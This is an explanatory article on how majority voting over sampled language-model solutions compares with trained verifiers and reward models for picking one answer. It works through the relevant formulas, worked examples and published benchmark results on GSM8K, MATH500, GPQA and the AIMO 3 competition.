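# Majority voting as the baseline that learned verifiers must beat

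## Choosing one answer from many samples

A user can give a large language model the same mathematics problem twenty times and get twenty worked solutions, often with several different final answers. Most users want one answer, so they need a rule for choosing it. A majority vote returns the most common final answer and takes almost no computation once the samples exist. Another method uses a verifier, a second trained model that estimates whether each solution is correct. A verifier needs labelled data to train and computing time to run, so it is worth using only where it finds right answers that a majority vote would have missed.

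### Why samples from one model differ

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network computes a number zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, write it as follows, with T for the setting that engineers call temperature:

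p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At temperature zero, all the probability falls on the highest-scoring token, so the output is deterministic. This is called greedy decoding. At any higher temperature, the software draws each token at random from the distribution. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different word early on can change the rest of the solution.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from PaLM-540B, a Google model. In the problem, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. One sampled solution subtracted both end stretches from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25.

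How much variety is useful depends on how many attempts the model gets. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, did best at temperature 0.2 with one attempt and at 0.8 with a hundred. Only one of the hundred attempts has to succeed, so it helps to make them more varied. Training can also reduce variety. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) found that as a model was fine-tuned longer on the same problems, its accuracy on one guess kept rising, but its chance of at least one success in a hundred guesses fell sharply. Cobbe and colleagues therefore stopped fine-tuning after two passes through the data.

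### What the pool contains and what comes out of it

Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single sample, before any selection. Pass@N, or coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct, so no method that only selects among those samples can beat it.

Researchers usually estimate coverage from a larger pool than the one they report on. If a problem has n samples and c of them are correct, the chance that k samples drawn from the pool include a correct one is

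pass@k = 1 − binom(n − c, k) / binom(n, k)

where binom(n, k) counts the ways to pick k items out of n; the reported figure averages this over all problems. With seven samples of which two are correct, pass@1 is 2/7, or 0.29, and pass@3 is 1 − 10/35, or 0.71. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 2/7)³ gives 0.64. Chen and colleagues warn against it because it is biased, and the bias runs downward.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish coverage from what they call precision, the ability to pick the correct samples out of the collection. For some tasks, a tool can identify the correct samples. Unit tests check a candidate program, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof. Mathematics word problems have no such tool. Researchers use an answer key to grade a test, but nobody has one for a new question.

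Selecting one sample can lose much of the benefit of drawing many. Chen and colleagues tested a further fine-tuned version of Codex on 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% with one sample per problem. With a hundred samples per problem, at least one program passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token under the model, without using the tests, solved 44.5%. For about a third of the problems, then, the pool contained a correct program but this rule chose an incorrect one.

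Weighting votes by the model's own probabilities works no better than counting them equally. When Wang and colleagues weighted each solution by its length-adjusted probability, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on school mathematics, against 74.4% with equal weights. The model gave nearly equal probabilities to right and wrong solutions. A selector needs another source of information to tell them apart, and this is the case for training a verifier.

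### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ in the labels they learn from. An outcome reward model learns from whole solutions, each labelled by whether its final answer is right. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to every training problem, compared the final answers with the answer key, and trained the verifier to predict whether they matched. These labels take little work to produce, but some are wrong, because a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning is still labelled correct.

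A process reward model (PRM) learns from a label on each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before it counted as correct, and every step from it onward as incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected far more step labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. These labels cost money, and the step scores must still be combined into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps are treated as independent. The usual alternative is to take the lowest step score. The product penalises longer solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, while their minimum stays at 0.95. In Lightman and colleagues' experiments,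 the choice between the product and the minimum made little difference.

Verifiers also differ in how they arrive at a score. A discriminative verifier reads the problem and the solution and outputs a number in one pass. In the usual design this is r = sigmoid(z), a value between 0 and 1, and training minimises −log r on correct solutions and −log(1 − r) on incorrect ones. A generative verifier first writes out a critique of the solution and then answers whether it is correct, Yes or No. Its score is the probability of "Yes". Since two critiques of one solution can disagree, Zhang and colleagues sample K of them and average:

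r = (1/K) Σₖ p(Yes | problem, solution, critiqueₖ)

Zhang and colleagues used K = 32 by default. In one of their showcase examples, a solution fails to account for the word "each" in a question about streaming prices. The discriminative verifier scored this wrong solution 0.999, and the generative one scored it 0.0015. However, a model has to generate every critique, so each one takes more compute. Zhang and colleagues also describe a "direct" form that answers Yes or No without written reasoning. They class it as generative because of how they train it, but it gives a number in one pass, so in use it belongs with the discriminative verifiers.

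Whether a verifier is discriminative or generative is independent of whether it judges outcomes or process. Cobbe and colleagues built a discriminative outcome reward model, and Lightman and colleagues built a discriminative process reward model. A general-purpose model with no special training also acts as a generative verifier when prompted to check a solution.

### Three rules on one pool

We write sᵢ for the i-th of N solutions, ans(sᵢ) for its final answer, and r(sᵢ) for its verifier score. Argmax means "the item for which the following quantity is largest", and 1{…} is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

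Majority vote: argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1{ans(sᵢ) = a}

Best-of-N: ans(sₘ), where m = argmaxᵢ r(sᵢ)

Weighted vote: argmaxₐ Σᵢ r(sᵢ) · 1{ans(sᵢ) = a}

Majority voting returns the most common answer among the samples, even if fewer than half of them agree on it, and needs no verifier. Wang and colleagues named this method self-consistency. Best-of-N returns the answer from the solution with the highest verifier score, regardless of how often that answer occurs. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the samples that give each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

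Suppose a model produces seven solutions to one problem, with three different answers among them.

| Answer | Verifier scores | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| B | 0.90, 0.80 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| C | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The majority vote returns A, best-of-N returns C, and the weighted vote returns B. The table doesn't show which answer is correct. If A is correct, both rules that use the verifier replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If B is correct, only the weighted vote succeeds. Replacing the majority answer with a different one is called an override. An override is a rescue if it changes a wrong answer to the correct one, and a regression if it changes the correct answer to a wrong one.

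Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while the weighted vote also depends on their size. A second verifier might rank the seven solutions identically but replace each score r with (1 + r)/2, which compresses the scores into the upper half of the scale. Best-of-N still returns C, but the weighted vote now returns A, with sums of 2.68 for A, 1.85 for B and 0.98 for C. If the original scores are instead raised to the tenth power, C wins the weighted vote. The weighted vote can therefore behave like a plain count or like best-of-N, depending on how sharply the verifier separates good solutions from bad ones.

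The two signals can also be combined in other ways. Cobbe and colleagues let only the top-ranked solutions vote. The top three in this pool are C, B and B, so the answer is B. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also tests pessimistic verification, which takes the average score of each answer and subtracts a penalty of α · ln N / (nₐ + 1), where nₐ is the number of samples with answer a. At the paper's setting of α = 0.5, this pool gives 0.14 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.46 for C, so B wins. Without the penalty, C would have won because its only sample has a high score.

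Any rule that counts or adds up answers needs a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for whole numbers and harder for algebraic expressions. Uesato and colleagues point out that majority voting and weighted voting are less general because they rely on exact matching of the final answers. Best-of-N does not need to match answers.

### Which came first

Trained verifiers predate self-consistency, the method of taking a majority vote over samples. In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers for school mathematics, drew 100 solutions per test problem and returned the one with the highest score. Their baseline was a fine-tuned model that answered once, at temperature zero, and the verifier improved on it about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. Wang and colleagues published self-consistency in March 2022 and presented it as a far simpler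 alternative to training a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues therefore could not have used it as an established baseline, though they did let their top-ranked solutions vote as a refinement of the verifier. In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues used the majority vote wherever they had no reward model, and in May 2023, Lightman and colleagues plotted it beside their own verifiers, remarking that it was "known to be a strong baseline". Omitting it from a verifier paper from 2023 or later can't be justified on the grounds that it was not yet established.

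### The tests

Six test sets recur in the experiments that compare these rules.

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released with their verifiers, holds about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The answers are whole numbers.
- MATH consists of 12,500 high-school competition problems, much harder than GSM8K, with answers that may be fractions or expressions.
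- MATH500 is a random subset of 500 MATH test problems. Lightman and colleagues held it back after moving the other 4,500 test problems into their training data.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high-school students. Each year brings 30 problems with whole-number answers, so one problem more or less moves a year's score by 3.3 points.
- GPQA asks difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Many papers use its "Diamond" subset, sometimes only in part: Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, took 64 questions from it.
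- LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from contest websites and records when each one appeared, so that testers can keep to problems newer than a model's training data. Hidden test cases decide whether a program is correct.

In the first five benchmarks, every solution ends in a number, an expression or a letter, so a majority vote can count matching answers. A LiveCodeBench solution is a whole program, and two correct programs rarely match line for line, so there are few matches to count.

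## What a majority vote gets right and where it fails

When answers can be counted, the long-run result of a majority vote on a problem depends on which final answer the model gives most often. Let p(a) be the probability that a single sample ends in answer a. As the number of samples N grows, the share of samples with answer a approaches p(a) by the law of large numbers, so the vote almost surely selects the answer with the largest p(a), provided no other answer ties with it. Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the vote's accuracy on one problem tends to 100% if the most probable answer is correct and to 0% if it is wrong. Over a whole test set, accuracy tends to the share of problems whose most probable answer is correct.

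Suppose the correct answer has probability 40% and three wrong answers have 25%, 20% and 15%. A single sample is right 40% of the time. With three samples, and ties broken at random, the vote is right 45% of the time. With a hundred samples, a normal approximation gives about 97%, and accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. The vote succeeds even though most samples are wrong, because the errors are split among three answers, each less likely than the correct one.

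Suppose the model gives the correct answer 35% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 20%. A single sample is right 35% of the time, but a vote over a hundred samples is right only about 13% of the time, and a vote over a thousand about 0.02%. The vote's accuracy approaches zero as the number of samples grows, even though coverage, the probability that at least one sample is correct, rises and is already 98.7% with ten samples.

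How fast the vote settles depends mostly on the gap between the two leading answers. Bay and Yearick propose a simpler guide, the effective number of answers, 1/Σp(a)², and advise stopping after roughly that many samples. In the first example this number is 3.5, but three samples give only 45% accuracy, so it is better treated as a minimum number of useful samples than as a stopping point.

### Why wrong answers scatter

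Mathematics problems often resemble the first example, even though it looks contrived. Correct solutions can take different routes but must end at the same value. The final number in a faulty solution depends on which mistake the model made and where. A dropped term, a slip in the second multiplication and a misread quantity usually lead to three different numbers, so none of them gets many votes.

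Bay and Yearick measured how much majority voting helps, using a public collection of 256 solutions to each MATH500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, while the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. More than half of the samples were correct on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which writers on self-consistency often cite, assumes that each voter is right more than half the time. That condition is needed when there are only two possible answers, but with many, the correct answer only has to be more common than each wrong one.

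If a problem is easy to misread in one particular way, many faulty solutions will share that misreading and reach the same wrong number, as in the second example. Wrong answers also have less room to scatter on multiple-choice tests. A GPQA question, for example, has only three wrong options, and its writers designed them to be plausible.

### Coverage rises while the vote stands still

Brown and colleagues recorded this pattern in 2024, two years before Bay and Yearick derived it. They drew 10,000 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried a majority vote, best-of-N and a weighted vote, using the reward model ArmoRM for the last two. Over the same range, the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. These methods level off at "several hundred samples" according to the paper's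 abstract, but at around 100 according to its results section.

The convergence argument predicts this result for the vote. The problems that enter coverage late are those where perhaps one sample in a hundred is correct, and an answer that rare will not be the most common. Bay and Yearick reanalysed the same research group's GSM8K samples and found that the 8-billion-parameter model scored 77% with one sample and 87% with the vote, while coverage was 100%. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 93% and 97%, also with 100% coverage.

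The two rules that used a reward model must have levelled off for a different reason, since best-of-N can in principle return an answer that occurs only once. Brown and colleagues checked whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, which no verifier could have recognised. They read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, including some to problems that the model rarely solved, and judged the reasoning sound in over 90%. There was therefore sound reasoning for a verifier to detect, but ArmoRM mostly missed it. This result covers only one reward model, from 2024, whereas the ceiling on majority voting applies to any model.

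### Correlated errors and the effective sample size

A common explanation for the ceiling is that samples from one model make the same mistakes, so that sixteen votes are worth far fewer than sixteen. Statisticians have a formula for this, which they developed for surveys that interview several people in each household. Let Yᵢ be 1 if sample i is correct and 0 otherwise, let p be the chance that it is correct, and let r be the correlation between any two of the Yᵢ, which is also the correlation between their errors. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the derivation. The variance of the average of n samples combines n variances of p(1 − p) each and n(n − 1) covariances of r · p(1 − p) each:

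Var(average) = p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

An average of m independent samples would have variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 16 and r = 0.3, the effective sample size is 16/5.5, or about 2.9. As n grows, it approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no number of samples is worth more than about 3.3 independent ones.

A vote over those million samples can still be more accurate than a vote among three independent voters, because r depends on what varies between the samples. Suppose a model is right on 60% of its samples for half the problems in a test and on 90% for the other half. Two samples on the same problem are correlated across this test, since both are more likely to be right on an easy problem. The correlation is 0.12, so the effective sample size can't exceed about eight. Eight independent voters who are each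 right 75% of the time would reach a correct majority about 93% of the time. The accuracy of the actual vote approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, because the correct answer leads on every problem.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result for votes between a right and a wrong answer. If voters share a factor S and are independent once S is fixed, then as the number of voters grows, the error rate approaches the probability that S pushes each voter's accuracy below one half. If no value of S does so, the error rate still approaches zero, but correlation means more voters are needed. When one model casts all the votes on a test, S is the question being answered.

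Bay and Yearick therefore separate two correlations. The first comes from differences in difficulty between problems, and in Brown and colleagues' data it lies between 0.41 and 0.61. At that level, 10,000 samples per problem give about as much information about the model's average accuracy as two independent samples per problem would, so a tester who wants a more precise average should add problems. This small effective sample size limits the precision of the test but not the accuracy of the vote. The second is the correlation that remains once the problem is fixed, which Bay and Yearick estimated at 0.0007 by comparing five separate sampling sessions on MATH500. Repeated samples on one problem are thus close to independent, and the vote's accuracy is limited because too many of them independently reach the same wrong answer.

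Correlation on a given question is a more serious problem when the voters are different models, which may have learned the same misconceptions. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which nine models acted as judges and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula, their nine votes are worth about two independent votes.

### The AIMO 3 competition

AIMO 3 was a 2026 competition in which programs had five hours on one processor to solve 50 olympiad-level problems. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) starts from the view that correlated errors limit the vote, and calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 equal 2.6 effective votes. If so, giving the attempts different instructions, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, should make their errors less correlated and improve the vote.

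Varying the instructions across attempts did not improve the vote. With identical instructions, eight attempts from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a vote that gave confident attempts more weight, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems per run over 21 runs, with a range of 34 to 42. Three mixtures of instructions scored 40, 40 and 38 in one run each, well within that range. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*. Varied instructions raised the share of Python exercises that GPT-4o-mini solved at least once in a hundred samples from 82.1% to 89.9%, but their analysis and experiments found that greater variety need not improve a majority vote. New kinds of attempt can produce a correct answer without making it the most common one.

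Nitarach explains the failure differently, reporting that the correlation between attempts was already negative on all 19 problem-and-model combinations where it could be computed. These figures carry no information. For a single problem with v correct attempts out of N, the study's estimator is

[v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²] / [(v/N)(1 − v/N)]

which simplifies to −1/(N − 1) whatever the value of v. It gives −0.5 for three attempts, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen, and those are the values in the study. The competition data therefore show neither that correlated errors limited the vote nor that high-temperature sampling had removed the correlation.

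The study also compares the vote with coverage. The competition's organisers put the same model's coverage at about 45.5 problems with 20 samples, against 42 for the best voting run. Nitarach calls this a six-point gap and attributes it to correct answers that lost the vote. The gap is actually 3.5 points, though coverage exceeds the average run by roughly six. Part of either gap must come from measuring coverage with 20 samples and the vote with eight, so it is unclear how many more problems a better selector could have got right.

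More votes can also reduce accuracy when the total time is fixed. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, solved an average of 31 problems with eight attempts at each but scored 26 with thirty-two, because each attempt had less time and per-attempt accuracy fell from 61% to 52%.

### Problems harmed and average accuracy

Majority voting pushes accuracy towards 100% on some problems and towards zero on others, so it can lower accuracy on most problems and still raise the average. For example, in a set of ten problems, the correct answer might have a probability of 10% on seven, where a wrong answer is more common, and 60% on the other three. A single sample would be right 25% of the time on average. A large vote would get the seven wrong and the three right, which raises the average to 30%.

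*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested majority voting on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, drawing 64 samples per question from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. It counted a question as harmed if a 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample. Voting harmed 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

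Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions and registered them publicly before analysing the other 151, though Bahuguna discloses that three of the exploratory questions were also among the 151. Voting harmed 60.3% of the 151 questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama, far above the registered threshold of 33%. Qwen's average score on these questions was 31.8% with or without voting, while Llama's rose from 25.2% to 30.5% with voting.

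The harmed share makes voting look worse than it is, because it counts a fall in accuracy from 5% to zero the same as a fall from 47% to zero. If a 64-sample vote is right on only 37% of questions, the most common answer must be wrong on most of the rest, and nearly all of those will count as harmed if the model ever answers them correctly. The harmed share therefore mostly reflects how hard these questions are for these models. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

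Bahuguna then tested two gates, which are rules for deciding from a few samples how far to trust the vote on a question. The agreement gate drew eight samples, returned their most common answer if at least three-quarters agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, about 0.1 points below always voting over 64, and used an average of 40 and 46 samples, respectively. The entropy gate used the model's average uncertainty over the words of four samples. Bahuguna picked its threshold on the held-out questions themselves, yet its score on them was still within 0.1 points of always voting.

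Neither gate was likely to avoid a popular wrong answer, since each could only choose between a small vote and a large one. Agreement also predicted correctness poorly. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly below its accuracy when agreement was low. A perfect rule that always picked the best number of samples for each question would have beaten single samples by 14 to 17 points, or perhaps 10 to 14 after allowing for choosing and scoring on the same samples.

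*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models and much smaller votes, comparing a five-sample vote with the model's greedy answer. It used Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at full 16-bit precision and compressed to 4 bits, on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH500. Across the eight combinations of model, precision and dataset, the vote was wrong where the greedy answer was right on 3% to 10.5% of problems, and right where the greedy answer was wrong on 4% to 12.5%. Voting raised average accuracy in seven combinations, by 1.5 to 7 points, and lowered it in one.

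| Study, model and test | Problems harmed | Average without voting | Average with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahuguna: Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Bahuguna: Llama-3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |
| Yang and colleagues: Gemma-3-1B, 16-bit, GSM8K | 4.0% | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| Yang and colleagues: Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 16-bit, GSM8K | 10.5% | 39.0% | 40.5% |
| Yang and colleagues: Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 4-bit, MATH500 | 7.0% | 12.5% | 9.5% |

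The two studies' shares of harmed problems are not comparable, because Bahuguna counts any drop in expected accuracy, while Yang and colleagues count only answers that changed from right to wrong. The single fall in the average is weak evidence because it comes from one sampling run, with 14 problems harmed and 8 helped. If you flipped a fair coin 22 times, you would get a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

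The failures in this second study probably also have a different cause. In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. On average, the 16-bit Qwen model gave 3.8 different answers in five samples. So few votes can't establish which answer the model favours, and some of these losses may be due to chance and would be reversed by a larger vote. Yang and colleagues expect larger votes to do less harm but did not test any.

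Their gate decides whether to vote at all. It generates the greedy answer first, then uses the model's confidence in that answer, and in most cases also features such as the length of the problem, to decide whether to draw five samples. At the chosen settings, it skipped the vote on 45% to 99% of problems and saved 36% to 79% of the generation computation, assuming the greedy answer can serve as one of the five votes. It kept 98.1% to 98.8% of the vote's accuracy, but Yang and colleagues had chosen each threshold to keep at least 98% on the same problems, and the lower ends of the confidence intervals are between 76% and 86%. There is no sign that the gate makes the answers more accurate.

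## Picking the highest-scored answer: reward models against the vote in mathematics

As N grows, best-of-N picks solutions with higher verifier scores, and very few solutions score that high. Its accuracy therefore depends increasingly on these high-scoring solutions, and a verifier that ranks most solutions sensibly can still rank those few badly.

Suppose that 30% of a model's samples on a problem are correct, and that a verifier gives its top score to 2% of the correct solutions and 1% of the wrong ones. The top score is evidence of correctness, since a correct solution is twice as likely to get it. But wrong solutions are more common, so in a thousand samples, about 6 of the 300 correct solutions and 7 of the 700 wrong ones get the top score. If best-of-N breaks ties at random and N is large enough that some sample almost surely has the top score, it picks a correct solution about 46%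 of the time (6/13). On the same problem, the majority vote's accuracy approaches 100% as N grows, provided that the correct answer is the most common one.

Best-of-N can do very well before it gets to that point. Suppose the same verifier also has a second-highest score, which it gives to 60% of the correct solutions and 3% of the wrong ones, and all other solutions share a low score. This verifier is fairly good, since it ranks a random correct solution above a random wrong one 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Suppose also that one wrong answer appears in 20% of the samples and the other wrong answers are all different.

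| Samples | Best-of-N | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 77% | 66% |
| 100 | 58% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 46% | nearly 100% |

With ten samples, a solution with the top score appears only 12% of the time, so best-of-N mostly chooses a solution with the second-highest score, and 90% of those are correct. With a thousand samples, it always chooses a solution with the top score, and most of those are wrong.

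In general, let p be the share of samples that are correct, t the share of correct solutions with the top score, and f the share of wrong solutions with it. For large N, the accuracy of best-of-N on the problem tends to

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

For this to reach 95%, the ratio t/f must be 19(1 − p)/p. That is about 2 if 90% of the samples are correct, 44 if 30% are, and 361 if 5% are, so a verifier has to be far more selective on hard problems. However, if a wrong answer is the most common one, the vote's accuracy tends to zero as the number of samples grows, while best-of-N keeps the accuracy the formula gives. Over a whole test, best-of-N beats the vote if it gains more on the problems where a wrong answer is the most common than it loses on the others.

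### From Cobbe to Lightman

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier on GSM8K. Accuracy rose until they drew about 400 solutions per problem, then declined. They suggested that drawing more solutions raises the risk of finding wrong ones that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among several top-ranked solutions made the result depend less on a single extreme score. The vote worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples, and with about the top thirty of 3,200.

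The first comparison between a vote and a trained verifier used samples from different models. Wang and colleagues scored 74.4% on GSM8K with a vote over 40 PaLM-540B samples, and compared this with the earlier record of about 55%, which Cobbe and colleagues had reached with a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a verifier of the same size. But PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single greedy answer. Most of the 19-point difference could therefore come from the change of model and from sampling, so the comparison can't show which selection rule is better.

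In 2023, Lightman and colleagues compared three ways of choosing an answer from the same 1,860 solutions to each MATH500 problem, all drawn from a generator based on GPT-4. Majority voting scored 69.6%, best-of-N with an outcome reward model 72.4%, and best-of-N with a process reward model 78.2%. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of samples, the opposite of what Cobbe and colleagues had found.

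Their choice of training data probably explains part of this. For human labelling, they favoured "convincing" solutions, which reached a wrong answer but got a high score from their best process reward model at the time. Such solutions make best-of-N fail in the example above, and labelling them teaches the next verifier to score them lower. The verifier was also as large as the generator and learned from the generator's own solutions.

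A further test applied the same models to 234 questions from recent examinations, with 100 samples per question. The process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the vote 61.3%. The outcome reward model's small lead over the vote came entirely from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, where it scored 49.1% against the vote's 32.8%. On the Advanced Placement examinations in calculus, chemistry and physics, it scored below the vote, by as much as 11 points in calculus. The process reward model scored above the vote on all four examinations.

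### Two training objectives that lost to the vote

Step labels from people are expensive, so later groups looked for ways to do without them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, trained a language model only on whole solutions labelled right or wrong, and defined its reward for a solution y as

r(y) = β · log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

Here π(y) is the solution's probability under the trained model, π₀(y) is its probability under the model before this training, and β is a constant. The logarithm of a solution's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the score of each step is the part of the sum that comes from that step's tokens. The solution's score was its lowest step score.

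Yuan and colleagues trained verifiers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four different objectives, using 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. They tested each verifier on MATH500 with three generators (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B) and with 4, 16 and 64 samples, then averaged the nine results. DPO averaged 50.4% and NCA 49.4%. Cross-entropy, at 48.4%, and KTO, at 45.7%, did not beat a majority vote over the same samples.

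The vote's average must therefore have been at least 48.4%. The main results omit the vote but include six publicly available reward models, four of which averaged between 45.6% and 46.9%. Those four must also have scored below the vote, as must the group's own versions of two earlier methods for training process reward models, which averaged 47.8% and 45.7%.

The winning objectives, DPO and NCA, learn from pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, whereas the losing ones, cross-entropy and KTO, learn from single labelled solutions. A model that learns from single solutions can reduce its training error by recognising which problems are hard, because most solutions to a hard problem are wrong. This doesn't help best-of-N, which only compares solutions to the same problem. One of the paper's variations supports this explanation. When Yuan and colleagues balanced right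 and wrong solutions within each problem, the cross-entropy verifier's average rose to 49.0%, and its score on 64 samples from the 70B generator rose from 67.2% to 72.0%. Balancing only over the whole dataset lowered the average to 47.8%.

### The Qwen team's best-of-8 tests

The most useful comparisons come from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, a different group from the one behind *Generative Verifiers*. The team drew eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven tests. They then compared a majority vote with best-of-8, which picks the solution a reward model scores highest, using twelve reward models. The table gives seven of the paper's rows and five of its tests. Minerva Math has university-level science and mathematics questions, OlympiadBench has olympiad problems,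 and MMLU STEM has multiple-choice questions on scientific subjects.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH | Minerva Math | Olympiad-Bench | MMLU STEM | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 96.7 | 87.1 | 41.2 | 44.4 | 73.8 | 66.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 97.3 | 85.4 | 37.9 | 40.4 | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 97.3 | 87.3 | 38.2 | 43.7 | 67.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97.1 | 88.0 | 42.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
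| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 97.9 | 88.5 | 42.6 | 49.9 | 78.7 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 97.6 | 88.7 | 46.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| Coverage (any of eight correct) | 98.1 | 92.0 | 49.3 | 59.6 | 90.5 | 74.7 |

Nine of the twelve reward models had average scores below the majority vote's, ranging from 61.6% to 64.9%. Seven of these nine were other groups' public models, and the team had trained the other two on public datasets. The three models that scored higher than the vote were the team's two new process reward models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and its older 72B outcome reward model. The new 7B model scored higher than the vote on all seven tests, by an average of 1.4 points.

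With only eight samples, an extreme score is unlikely to be the main cause of these losses. A simpler cause is that a verifier has far more correct answers to lose than to gain. On average, the vote is right on 66.2% of the problems, and on another 8.5% a correct solution is among the samples but loses the vote. A verifier that recovered a third of that 8.5% would gain 2.8 points, but it would lose them all if it also picked a wrong answer on one in every 23 problems the vote got right.

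The losing models may also look somewhat worse than they are because the team multiplied the step scores of every process reward model in the comparison. Several of these models, including Math-Shepherd, learned from labels made by Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model completes the solution several times from a given step and the label depends on how many completions reach the right answer. Each step's score is therefore a forecast for the whole solution, and multiplying these forecasts makes little sense. Zhang and colleagues found that for such models, the score of the last step works significantly better than the product.

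The team's own first attempts also scored below the vote's 66.2%. They collected about 500,000 problems and labelled each step by running eight completions from it. The resulting 7B model scored 65.5%, or 64.4% when they trained it on the fraction of successful completions instead of a yes-or-no label. In a further comparison, training on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels gave 65.9%, the same solutions labelled by a larger language model gave 65.3%, and the human labels of Lightman and colleagues gave 64.9%. For the final models, the team kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the larger model's labels agreed on where the error was. This filter discarded about 60% of the data in their trials.

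A verifier's skill at finding errors was a poor predictor of its best-of-8 performance. ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can locate the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The model trained on human labels scored 56.5 on this test and the model trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo-labelled solutions scored 40.1, yet the second model was better at picking answers. The 72B outcome reward model was also better at picking answers than the new 7B process reward model, although it scored 38.9 on ProcessBench and the 7B model scored 73.5.

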